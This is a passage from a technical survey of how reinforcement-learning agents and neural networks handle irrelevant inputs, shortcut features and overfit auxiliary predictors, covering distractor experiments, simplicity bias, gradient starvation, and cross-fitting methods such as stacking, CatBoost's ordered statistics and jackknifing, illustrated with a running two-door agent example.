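Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested a mild case by adding between 2 and 128 random numbers to the observations in 20 tasks, drawing new ones at every step. Rewards fell only moderately as more numbers were added. In a harder version, they multiplied the combined real and random inputs by a fixed matrix, so that every input the agent saw was a mixture. The agent could in principle undo the mixing, but all the methods got much worse as the noise grew stronger. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activity, improved most methods. It raised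 SAC's reward from 234 to 484 on a four-legged running task, but lowered it from 635 to 535 on a two-legged one.

Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) used far more noise inputs in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their Humanoid robot has 376 real inputs, and at 90% noise they added 3,384 random ones. SAC failed to learn a decent policy in a million steps. They then gave the network a sparse first layer with only a fifth of the usual connections, and regularly replaced the weakest connections with new random ones. This network learned about as well as standard SAC did without noise, so the task was still learnable from the noisy observations, and the failure came from how the ordinary network learned.

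*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) reports the most severe results. The table gives SAC's average return on three of the paper's tasks.

| Task | Real inputs | No distractors | 6 distractors | 50 distractors | 100 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 925 | 748 | 12 | 8 |
| Cheetah | 17 | 472 | 508 | 113 | 63 |
| Walker | 24 | 785 | 857 | 902 | 414 |

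Liu and colleagues conclude that the ratio of distractors to real inputs predicts failure better than the number of distractors. They attribute the failures to limited network capacity and training time, and accept that a large enough policy could learn to ignore the distractors. But unlike the set of 6 distractors, the sets of 50 and 100 included inputs that imitated the statistics of real joints and inputs that drifted as the episode progressed. This may explain why 50 distractors ruined performance on Reacher, while 128 random numbers did only moderate damage in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Luo and colleagues also trained for nearly seven times as many steps, which may explain the difference instead, and neither paper separates the two explanations.

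Liu and colleagues randomise the agent's actions for a while, find which inputs those actions affect, and hide the rest. With 50 distractors, this raised the Reacher return from 12 to 929. The method would not suit the two-door agent, because its actions do not affect the photograph, which would be hidden along with the bit.

Ignoring a single useless bit beside a readable photograph is far easier than any of these cases, but a predictor that outputs hundreds of numbers is closer to them.

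### Chance correlations

A single random bit is unlikely to match the right doors by chance, except over very few training contexts. A signal made of many bits has more chances to match. Suppose that the agent sees N random bits, each fixed once for each training context, and that there are n contexts. A given bit matches the right door in all n contexts with probability 2^(−n). It names the wrong door every time with the same probability, and is then just as useful in training, since the agent can do the opposite. The probability that at least one of the N bits does one or the other is

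1 − (1 − 2^(1−n))^N.

For 1,000 bits and 10 contexts this is about 86%. For 20 contexts it is about 0.2%.

An imperfect match can also mislead the agent. If the photograph is right 75% of the time, a bit that happens to match 85% of the training scenes looks more reliable.

| Training contexts | Some bit matches or mirrors every answer | Some bit matches or mirrors at least 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | nearly 100% |
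| 20 | 0.2% | 92% |
| 40 | practically 0% | 0.8% |

So 20 contexts are enough to rule out a bit that matches every answer by chance, but not one that matches most of them. Combinations of bits are a bigger problem, because with 1,000 random bits, some weighted sum will almost certainly reproduce any list of answers for up to about 1,000 contexts. A network that finds such a sum has in effect used the bits to identify each scene and memorised its answer. A one-bit signal can distinguish at most two scenes, but a long vector from an auxiliary predictor can identify every scene in the training set.

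In all these figures, n is the number of contexts, because repeated episodes count only if the signal changes between them. When sensor noise changes at every step, any chance pattern in it soon disappears. But an input that stays fixed within a level, such as the background scenery that game agents are known to overfit to, can mislead an agent throughout training.

The number of contexts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of bits, N, because each extra context halves the number of bits that still fit. Keeping the probability of a perfect coincidence below 1% takes 18 contexts for 1,000 bits and 28 for a million.

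### The price of finding what matters

The same logarithm appears in a theorem about full reinforcement-learning problems. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines the Exogenous Markov Decision Process, in which the state consists of d factors, each with S possible values. At most k of them, the *endogenous* factors, determine the reward and may respond to the agent's actions. The other factors, called *exogenous*, evolve on their own in arbitrarily complex patterns and do not affect the endogenous ones. The paper gives the example of a hiker on a forest trail, where birds overhead fly in patterns that don't matter to the hiker. The agent does not know which factors are which.

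Suppose a state has d factors, each with S possible values, and only k of the factors matter. A tabular learner that treats every combination of factors as a separate state needs a number of episodes polynomial in S^d. If someone told it which factors matter, S^d would become S^k. For 100 two-valued factors of which three matter, this reduces the number of states from about 10^30 to 8. The learner can also avoid S^d by trying every set of k factors and keeping the best resulting policy, but this multiplies the number of episodes by roughly d^k.

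Efroni and colleagues give an algorithm, ExoRL, that does much better. With probability at least 1 − δ it finds a policy within ε of the best possible return, using a number of episodes of order at most

A·S^(3k)·H²·(S^k + H²)·k³·log(dSAH/δ)·(1/ε² + 1/η²),

where A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, and η is explained below. The total number of factors d appears only inside the logarithm. With two actions, ten steps and δ = 5%, going from 100 two-valued factors to 10,000 raises the bound by about 41%.

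The proof uses the restriction lemma, which is related to the invariance argument. Suppose an agent tries to bring any given set of factors to a chosen state, using a policy that depends only on those factors. By the lemma, the highest achievable probability of success stays the same if the exogenous factors are removed from the policy's input. ExoRL therefore looks for the smallest set of factors that does as well as any other. That set cannot contain an exogenous factor, since removing it would give a smaller set that does equally well. When the algorithm has to estimate the probabilities from data, it adds a small penalty for each factor so that chance variation does not lead it to include an irrelevant one.

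How the data is collected also matters. If a policy reacts to an exogenous factor, say by turning left whenever a bird passes, the agent's position becomes correlated with the birds, and later tests can wrongly identify the birds as relevant. ExoRL avoids this by exploring only with policies that depend on endogenous factors. An ordinary agent has no such restriction, so once it begins to follow a useless signal, its data can contain the same kind of misleading correlation.

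The algorithm checks every set of up to k factors, so its running time grows as d^k. For 100 factors, there are about 167,000 sets of up to three, but more than 17 trillion sets of exactly ten. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a faster method exists. They also assume that the agent can reach every reachable endogenous state with probability at least η, and do not know whether this assumption is necessary.

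The result does not apply to deep reinforcement learning, because PPO and SAC do not search for the smallest sufficient set of inputs. *Where to Intervene* (2025) uses a much less favourable bound for ordinary neural networks, taken from deep-learning theory. The error in estimating values or policies is at most of order n^(−β/(β + d)), where n is now the number of samples, d is the number of inputs, and β measures how smooth the target function is. For β = 2, halving this bound takes 4 times as much data with 2 inputs and 1,024 times as much with 18. Networks often do better than this upper limit, but d includes irrelevant inputs as well as relevant ones.

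ExoRL's guarantee is also stated in episodes, each of which must start from a fresh random draw of all the factors, so that every episode is a new test of the irrelevant ones. An agent that replays a fixed set of levels does not meet that condition.

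## Experiments on supervised networks: why easy features win

The inputs an ordinary neural network ends up using depend partly on how easy they are to use, whereas ExoRL searches for the smallest set of inputs that is sufficient. The clearest evidence comes from supervised learning, where every training example includes its correct answer. These experiments involved no agent and no reward, so applying their results to the two doors is an inference.

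### Rules that pass the ordinary test

Geirhos and colleagues grouped many known failures of neural networks under the name "shortcut learning". In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common the disease was there.

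This is a shortcut in their narrower sense, because the rule works on new scans from the same hospitals but fails on scans from other hospitals. The intended rule, based on signs of the disease, would work on both. Most benchmarks take their test examples from the same source as the training data, so a high score can't show which rule the network learned.

In the two-door example, the result of an ordinary test depends on which scenes the classifier was trained on. Suppose a designer has 1,200 scenes, trains the agent on 1,000 and tests it on the other 200. If the classifier was trained on all 1,200, its bit is still about 98% accurate on the test scenes, and the agent passes by following it. Only scenes that are new to both the agent and the classifier would expose this reliance.

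### Predictivity and availability

A feature's *predictivity* is how well it predicts the target, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract and use it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets in which they could vary the two independently.

Each example belongs to one of two classes and has two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and a feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign matches the class. The core feature's predictivity was 90%, and the shortcut's ranged from 50% to 90%. Hermann and colleagues set each feature's availability by multiplying the feature by a scale factor, its *amplification*, before mixing both features into a list of 100 inputs. Amplification makes a feature larger but no more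 informative. They also tried *nesting*, which passes a feature through layers of a random network that the learner then has to undo.

The optimal classifier may also rely partly on the shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues defined *shortcut bias* as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance, on a scale from −1 to 1. They measured reliance with 900 test points covering all combinations of the two features, including many where the features disagree.

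When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. In another test, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased in that test, and nesting the core feature more deeply also increased the bias.

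The pattern also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues encoded the two features as the colours of a circle and a square, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network. The network was biased towards the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on pictures where bird and background didn't match fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or making the background grey all raised that accuracy.

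### Linear and nonlinear networks

Hermann and colleagues also proved a result about very wide networks with one hidden layer. They asked how strongly a network's output responds to a small change in each feature's amplification. A linear network responds equally to both features, whatever their amplifications. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the two responses differ by a positive factor times

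a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ, which determines its predictivity, is the distance of its class averages from zero. If two features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one, which has the larger a.

The paper's conversion gives μ = 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and μ = 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The weaker feature would then win if it were amplified about 24% more. A 75% feature would need about three times the amplification of a 98% feature to win.

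These thresholds are rough. The proof replaces the exact formula for ReLU networks with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples in each class lie close together. It also gives little information about the size of the bias, because the first eight derivatives of the responses are equal and only the ninth differs. The experiments are better evidence that the effect is large enough to matter.

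### Which patterns a network learns first

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain shortcuts by how quickly a network learns different features. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) can be pictured as a table whose entry for each pair of examples measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. If a network responds mainly to backgrounds, two pictures with the same background will have a large entry.

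The kernel's *eigenfunctions* are patterns of output across the examples, and training changes each pattern independently. Each has an eigenvalue λ. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue is learned ten times as fast. The formula assumes a very wide network, whose kernel hardly changes during training.

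Lim and colleagues proved that in a linear network, patterns aligned with larger clusters of examples have larger eigenvalues. If 95% of water birds appear over water, the network first learns the pattern those examples share. The larger cluster can also keep more influence after training. In the simplest case, the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and one unit from the origin, and a cluster with a share π of the data gets weight π/(v + π), where v is the variance within clusters. With v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the imbalance is much smaller.

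This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are unbiased. Hermann and colleagues looked for networks relying on a feature more than the statistics justify. Lim and colleagues' weights are the best linear fit to the training data, and that fit properly favours the larger cluster.

They then tested more realistic networks. A ResNet-18 pretrained on a large image collection recognised 93% of water birds over water but only 47% of those over land. Lim and colleagues measured a labelling's availability by how closely it aligned with the kernel's largest eigenvalues, and report that shortcut labels were more available than correct ones. The gap was clear on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour hints at the class (0.098 ± 0.013). On Waterbirds, with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gap was smaller than its variation between runs (0.015 ± 0.045). Lim and colleagues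 also chose the Waterbirds shortcut labels using the network's own predictions, which makes that comparison partly circular.

Their most relevant finding for overfit predictors is that a shortcut's availability rose with its correlation with the correct label. Memorisation raises the two-door bit's training accuracy to 98%, which gives the agent a reason to follow it. If the finding carries over, the higher accuracy also makes the bit easier to learn.

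### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules. It often helps, because simple rules tend to generalise. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that it can be extreme. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it.

In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Several standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Swapping in random photographs had no effect on their predictions, while swapping in random digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were also learnable, since one of the networks scored 95.4% when trained on them alone.

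A second experiment more closely resembles the two doors. One simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, and several complex features did so every time. Networks trained on all of them scored about 95% on new data, but fell to chance when Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple feature. When trained without the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

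The networks' training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, higher than the simple feature alone could give. They had presumably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the complex features, as an agent might do with the 20 training scenes where its bit is wrong.

Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn a simple feature while its weights on an equally predictive complex one stay close to their starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined features more rigorously and established that such networks favor simple ones. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) reports a similar result for two-layer convolutional networks, which learn the spurious feature quickly and barely learn the core feature.

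### Gradient starvation

An easy feature can also stop a network from learning a harder one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. (The missing updates in GRPO that Nie, Wu and colleagues describe under the same name have a different cause.)

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the idea for networks trained with cross-entropy loss, where an example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability the network still gives to the wrong answer. Once an easy feature lets the network classify an example confidently, that probability is close to zero, and the example contributes little to learning anything else. The paper proves that, in a simplified model of a wide network with two linked features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's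 final response to the weaker one.

Its example is a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book perfectly by learning to follow the arrows, which leaves it no incentive to learn chess. The arrows resemble the output of a classifier that has memorised the answers. According to the paper, the problem is that the network fails to learn chess as well, not that it learns the arrows.

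A short calculation, not from a published source, estimates the size of the effect at the two doors. Suppose a supervised network has already given the bit its log-odds weight but has not begun to use the photograph. If the bit is right with probability c, the average gradient towards using the photograph is 4c(1 − c) times what it would be without the bit. A bit that is right 60% of the time leaves 96% of the gradient, a 90% bit leaves 36%, a 98% bit leaves 8% and a perfect bit leaves none.

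The paper's remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises large network outputs so that no single feature can make the network extremely confident. On a version of Colored-MNIST in which the link between colour and class reversed after training, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. A network that never saw colour scored 73.0%. However, the method's settings for this experiment were tuned with access to the test conditions, which a designer would not normally have. The improved network still followed colour when that was the only feature available, so it had learned both colour and digit shape. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the method raised accuracy in classifying hair colour from 40% to 83% on the worst group.

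Lim and colleagues showed in a linear analysis that a very strong spectral decoupling penalty gives the same decision boundary as ordinary squared-error training, which still favours the shortcut. For an agent with an overfit bit, the penalty might preserve some ability to read photographs, but it would not make the agent choose the photograph over the bit, because the bit is more reliable in training.

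### When networks learn the harder feature

Simplicity bias is not always so extreme. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus D bits per example to correct its errors. With N examples, a complex rule gives a shorter description than a simple one when

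N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

They tested this on digits that carried both a colour and a small watermark. With little data, networks used the simple but unreliable colour, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. But more data did not always help. When the watermarks were more predictive in training than the shapes, networks with enough data went on to learn these complicated patterns, which did not carry over to other conditions.

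According to the formula, a network switches to the complex rule only if that rule produces fewer training errors than the simple one. When the predictor is overfit, using the photograph produces more training errors than using the bit, so more scenes of the same kind would never make the network switch to the photograph.

The agent could still learn to use both, but the benefit would be small. In the example with a 75% accurate photograph and a 98% accurate bit, using the photograph as well as the bit saves about 0.015 bits per scene, compared with 0.189 if the bit were absent. By this measure, the agent needs about twelve times as many scenes before learning to read photographs is worthwhile.

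*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports both successes and failures with parity features, which depend on whether the number of ones in certain unknown positions is odd or even. Longer strings make these features harder to learn. With two features and at least 80,000 training examples, both a plain network and a Transformer (the design behind most language models) learned to use the better feature.

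The networks did worse when Paren combined one perfect feature with five easy ones that were each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks usually failed to use the perfect feature once its string reached ten bits. Unlimited new examples helped the plain network, but the Transformer often did worse than before within the same number of training steps. The two networks also differed in size and training settings, so design alone may not explain the contrast.

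A network may also learn a harder feature without using it much. *Last-layer retraining* tests for this. It freezes everything except the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a decision, and retrains that layer on data where the shortcut no longer works. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) presents the method as a remedy for shortcut reliance. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare training methods on several image and text problems. Features from ordinary training were almost as useful as those from methods designed to prevent shortcuts. In these cases the networks had largely learned the core features but had given them too little weight.

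This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignored the complex features entirely. One likely reason is that the simple feature was always right in most of their datasets, whereas datasets such as Waterbirds contain many exceptions. Earlier training also affects how much a network relies on a shortcut. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to separate dogs from cats when fur colour was a shortcut. A network trained from scratch relied on colour, but one already trained on images that included dogs and cats relied more on the animals themselves.

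For a two-door agent, last-layer retraining would need scenes outside the classifier's training set. It could work well if the agent started with a pretrained image network. An agent that learned its visual features while it had access to a bit that was 98% accurate might have few useful features to recover, like Hüyük and colleagues' maze agent whose images hid the door.

### A classifier's output as an easy feature

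A classifier's output is usually one number that is already close to a decision. The agent only has to pass it through, whereas interpreting a photograph takes several layers of processing. These experiments therefore suggest that the output would be highly available and that the agent would learn to follow it early, though none of them tested this.

However, the bit is only one value among thousands of pixels, and Hermann and colleagues found that a small footprint makes a feature less available. The bit should be more available if the designer scales it up or adds it after the image has been reduced to a few dozen numbers. A small feature can still be more available than a larger one, as Lim and colleagues found when they added a patch of three by three pixels to the corner of some digit images. Their network relied on the patch mainly early in training and later learned much of the digit's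 shape as well.

An uninformative bit is just as easy to read, but ease alone doesn't make a network use it. By the same calculation, a bit that is right only 50% of the time doesn't weaken the training pressure to use the photograph. Some of Paren's datasets paired a useful feature with pure noise, and the number of noise bits made little difference except when training data were scarce.

Training on rewards may make gradient starvation worse than in supervised learning. With cross-entropy loss, the weight on a bit that is correct 98% of the time settles near its log-odds of 3.89, because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. An agent that maximises reward always gains slightly from increasing that weight, so the weight has no natural limit. At a weight of 8, the gradient towards using the photograph is only about 0.1% of its starting value. An entropy bonus would preserve more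 of that gradient by keeping the policy less certain.

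## Experiments on two-stage systems: learning from another model's predictions

The closest tested counterpart to an agent with an overfit predictor is a two-stage system, in which a second model learns from the first model's output. The second model often has other inputs too, which correspond to the agent's own evidence. If both models train on the same labelled examples, the second is in the same position as the two-door agent, except that it learns from correct answers instead of rewards.

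### Stacking and cross-fitting

*Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) proposed training a second-level model to combine the predictions of several first-level models, a method now known as stacking. The second-level model needs examples that pair those predictions with the correct answers. Wolpert points out that answering correctly on the training data is trivial, because a look-up table can do it. A model's predictions on its own training data therefore reveal little about how it errs on new questions.

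Wolpert's solution is to remove one example, train the first-level models on the rest, and use them to predict the removed example's answer. Their predictions and the true answer form one training example for the second level, and repeating this for every example gives a full training set. Wolpert then retrains the first-level models on all the data to make predictions for new inputs. Breiman (1996), in *Stacked Regressions*, similarly used cross-validation data to choose the weights in a weighted sum of predictions.

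Training a separate model for every example is expensive. Cross-fitting usually divides the data into K groups, called folds, and Höfling and Tibshirani (2008), in *A study of pre-validation*, give 5 or 10 as the usual choice of K. For a designer with 1,000 two-door scenes and K = 5, the procedure would be:

1. Split the scenes at random into five folds of 200.
2. Set one fold aside and train a classifier on the other 800 scenes.
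3. Record this classifier's bit for each of the 200 scenes in the fold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other folds, so that every scene has a held-out bit.
5. Train the agent on all 1,000 scenes with the recorded bits.
6. Train a final classifier on all 1,000 scenes and use it for new scenes.

Every step that uses the labels has to happen inside step 2. One of Höfling and Tibshirani's predictors starts by picking the 70 genes most correlated with the outcome, and picking them once from all the patients would leak information into every fold. Near-copies of a scene also have to go into the same fold. The final classifier trains on 25% more scenes than the others, so it will probably be a little more accurate than the bits the agent learned from, and the agent may rely on it slightly too little.

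*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 benchmark datasets, tested whether stacking on held-out predictions still makes models look better than they are. Its author predicted a standardised effect above 0.3 but found −0.22, meaning that the procedure made models look slightly worse than they are. However, *PSEO* (2025) warns that long chains of stacked models can overfit as layers are added, even with held-out predictions at every layer, and counters this by randomly hiding some predictions during training.

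### How much extra weight in-sample predictions get

Höfling and Tibshirani had measurements of 4,918 genes for each of 78 breast-cancer patients, along with six clinical facts such as age and tumour size. One model used the genes to predict whether a patient's prognosis was poor. A second model, a logistic regression, combined that prediction with the clinical facts. It adds up its weighted inputs to get the log-odds of a poor prognosis, so its weights work much like those in the rule for trusting two cues.

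Shang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-validation Revisited*, ran similar comparisons on 295 breast-cancer patients and on synthetic data for 300 people with 5,000 genetic variants each. The table gives the weight that the second model put on the first model's prediction. The scales differ between rows, so the weights can only be compared within a row.

| Data and first model | Weight with in-sample predictions | Weight with held-out predictions |
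|---|---|---|
| 78 patients, 70-gene rule | 4.10 | 1.54 |
| 78 patients, penalised regression | 5.62 | 0.72 |
| 295 patients | 3.95 | 1.28 |
| Synthetic genetics | 1.11 | 0.16 |

In-sample predictions got between 2.7 and 7.8 times as much weight as held-out ones. In the first row, a prediction of poor prognosis multiplied the odds by about 60 when it was in-sample and by about 5 when it was held out.

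In the synthetic data, the second model also gave less weight to other evidence when it trained on in-sample predictions. Its weights on four other factors that influenced the outcome were about 7 to 11 times smaller than when it trained on held-out predictions. Its R² on new data was −0.293, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone, compared with 0.699 for the model trained on held-out predictions. The difference was much smaller in the data from 295 real patients, where error rates on new patients were 45.1% with in-sample predictions and 41.2% with held-out predictions.

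In another simulation, Shang and colleagues compared each model's error on its training data with its error on new data. The model trained on in-sample predictions had an error of 5,979 on its training data and 37,300 on new data, more than six times as large. The model trained on held-out predictions had errors of 31,066 and 35,578. On new data, then, using in-sample predictions increased the error by only about 5%. In-sample predictions can make training error a poor guide to error on new data without making the model much worse.

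### Target leakage in CatBoost

Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, analyse a case simple enough to work out by hand. CatBoost is a software library for gradient boosting, which makes predictions by adding up many small decision trees. Some inputs, such as a user ID, are categories with no natural numerical value. A common approach is to replace each category with a *target statistic*, an estimate of the average label in that category:

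(sum of the labels in the category + a·p) / (number of examples in the category + a)

Here p is a default value, and a sets how strongly the formula pulls the statistics of small categories towards p. The statistic is a simple predictor of the label. If an example's statistic includes that example's own label, it is an in-sample prediction, and its distribution differs between training and test examples. This is a form of *target leakage*, in which an input contains information about the answer that will not be available when the model is used.

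In the paper's extreme example, every training example has its own category and the labels are coin flips. The statistic for an example with label y is (y + a·p)/(1 + a). With a = 1 and p = 0.5, it is 0.75 for examples with label 1 and 0.25 for examples with label 0, so a decision tree can classify the training data perfectly with a single split between the two values. A new example belongs to a category with no training examples, so its statistic is 0.5 whatever its label. The tree puts all new examples on the same side of the split and is right half the time.

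Leaving out only the example's own label can still leak that label, but in reverse. Suppose that 1,000 examples all belong to one category and half have label 1. For an example with label 1, the others include 499 ones, and the statistic is (499 + 0.5)/(999 + 1) = 0.4995. For an example with label 0, it is 0.5005. A split at 0.5 again classifies the training data perfectly and fails on new examples.

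The same could happen at the two doors. Suppose the prize is on the left in exactly 500 of the 1,000 scenes, and the classifier has learned only which side is more common. With leave-one-out, removing a left scene makes "right" more common, and vice versa, so the bit is wrong on every training scene and the agent learns to do the opposite. Folds weaken this leak because all 200 scenes in a fold get the same bit, so doing the opposite would be right on only about 52.5% of training scenes. (These two-door figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.) Leave-one-out is not always so harmful. Shang and colleagues used it for their held-out predictions, which still worked far better than in-sample ones.

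CatBoost's solution is *ordered* target statistics. It shuffles the training examples and computes each example's statistic only from those that come earlier in the order. The example's own label therefore doesn't affect its statistic, even by being left out of a total. For new examples, it uses the whole training set. Examples near the start have noisy statistics because few others precede them, so CatBoost uses several different orders.

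Prokhorenkova and colleagues compared the variants on eight datasets. The table shows how much higher the log loss (cross-entropy loss) on test data was with the other variants than with ordered statistics.

| Labels used for each statistic | Smallest increase | Median increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including the example's own | 1.1% | 23% | 57% |
| All except the example's own | 1.6% | 4.2% | 27% |
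| Only those in a separate part of the data | 0.9% | 1.6% | 8.3% |

Using a separate part of the data avoids the leak but leaves fewer examples for training. Including the example's own label did the least harm on a dataset where every category was common, presumably because one label hardly changes the average of a large category. Leave-one-out did worse on that dataset (5.5% against 1.1%).

Gradient boosting has a similar problem between its own stages, because each new tree learns from the errors of earlier trees that trained on the same labels. Prokhorenkova and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two trees, the resulting bias is proportional to 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of training examples. CatBoost can also apply its ordering method to this problem, but the benefit was small. Without it, log loss rose by 3.9% on one of nine datasets and changed by at most 1.1% on the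 other eight, falling slightly on four of them.

### Parsers and word classes

A test in language processing had a milder outcome. A dependency parser identifies which word each word in a sentence depends on, such as the noun an adjective describes. Parsers often take each word's class, or tag, such as noun or verb, as an input. Human annotators supply the correct tags in the training data, but in use the tags come from an automatic tagger that makes mistakes. Many developers therefore train the parser on held-out tags produced by cross-fitting, which this field calls *jackknifing*.

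Agić and Schluter (2017), in *How (not) to train a dependency parser*, found that about 80% of 70 parsing papers that used jackknifing chose ten folds. They tested that choice in 26 languages by training parsers on correct tags and on held-out tags from 2 to 20 folds. Two folds still let the tagger train on half of the data, so they also tried taggers trained on as little as 5%. The test sentences were tagged either by an ordinary tagger (94% accurate) or by one built for languages with little annotated text (72% accurate). The table gives the average percentage of words that the parser attached to the right word.

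| Tags in training | Tested with 94% tagger | Tested with 72% tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 79.7 | 60.6 |
| Held-out tags, best number of folds | 80.8 | 64.7 |
| Held-out tags, best share of training data | 80.8 | 68.6 |
| Tags from the 72% tagger | 76.2 | 75.4 |

The comparison does not include in-sample predictions, but the first row stands in for an extremely overfit tagger, because a tagger that had memorised its training sentences would produce the correct tags for them. With the 94% tagger, training on perfect tags scored only 1.1 points below jackknifing, and that gap slightly overstates jackknifing's advantage because Agić and Schluter picked the best setting for each language with hindsight. This fits the theory, in which a drop in a signal's accuracy does little harm as long as the signal remains better than the other evidence.

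With the 72% tagger, training on correct tags instead of the tagger's own output lowered the score by 14.8 points. That loss was about 13 times as large as with the 94% tagger, while the drop in tag accuracy was about five times as large. In the two-door example with photographs of varying quality, the loss also grows faster than the gap.

With the 94% tagger, ten folds came within 0.2 points of the best share of training data on average, but with the 72% tagger they fell 4.6 points short because the held-out tags were far more accurate than the tags the parser would get in use. Cross-fitting corrects for memorised answers, but it can't prepare the second model for a predictor that gets worse for some other reason.

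Agić and Schluter also trained parsers on tags without words and tested them on other languages with the 72% tagger. Training on correct tags worked slightly better than training on the tagger's own output, by 1.1 points in one version and 0.1 in another. This may be because a parser without words has little other evidence to use. The change of language may also have contributed.

### Cross-fitting in a robot-learning method

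*PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested cross-fitting in a method for training robots. A critic network predicts the return from the robot's current situation. Its predictions help to score recorded stretches of 20 actions, but are not an input to the policy. The score combines the rewards along the way with the change in predicted return from start to end. The best 30% of stretches in each task get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative". The policy learns from both kinds, with the label as an input, and in use it always receives "positive".

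A critic that has memorised how an episode ended may predict that ending from the start, so its predictions would not show which parts of the episode affected the outcome. The policy would then learn from worse labels. But it can't rely too heavily on the critic at deployment, because it never receives the critic's output as an input.

Zhao and colleagues use cross-fitting to avoid memorised scores, keeping each episode whole within one fold. The table compares this with in-sample scoring on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin, both of which change conditions between training and testing. Success rates are averages over five training runs. The last column is the critic's average error in predicting returns on new episodes.

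| Scoring | Updates per critic | LIBERO-Plus success | RoboTwin success | Critic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample | 8,000 | 84.8% | 43.4% | 0.054 |
| Two folds (default) | 8,000 | 87.0% | 45.2% | 0.048 |
| Five folds | 8,000 | 84.7% | 43.3% | 0.047 |
| Two folds, same total updates as in-sample | 4,000 | 84.1% | 42.7% | not reported |

Two-fold scoring raised success by about two percentage points and reduced the critic's error by 11%. Five-fold scoring had the lowest critic error but did no better than in-sample scoring. If memorised scores were the main problem, it should have helped about as much as two-fold scoring. With the same total number of critic updates, two-fold scoring did slightly worse than in-sample scoring.

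The lower critic error is also hard to explain, because cross-fitting changes which episodes a critic scores and gives each critic less training data, and neither change has an obvious reason to make it more accurate on new episodes. Other departures from the default settings lowered success by similar amounts. For example, labelling the best 20% or 40% of stretches as positive, instead of 30%, lowered success on LIBERO-Plus by 2.8 and 2.5 points respectively. The drop with in-sample scoring may therefore partly reflect how well the default settings happen to work together.

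## Experiments on agents given a signal of set quality

Cross-fitting gives an agent predictions during training that are about as accurate as the ones it will see later. This helps only if the agent learns to rely on them about as much as their accuracy justifies. Researchers can test this by building signals of known quality and checking whether agents rely more on the better ones.

Most of the experiments below kept the signal's quality the same in training and testing. They can show whether agents rely more on a better signal when its quality is stable, but not what happens when quality drops in testing, as it does with an overfit predictor.

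### A noisy forecast of a share price

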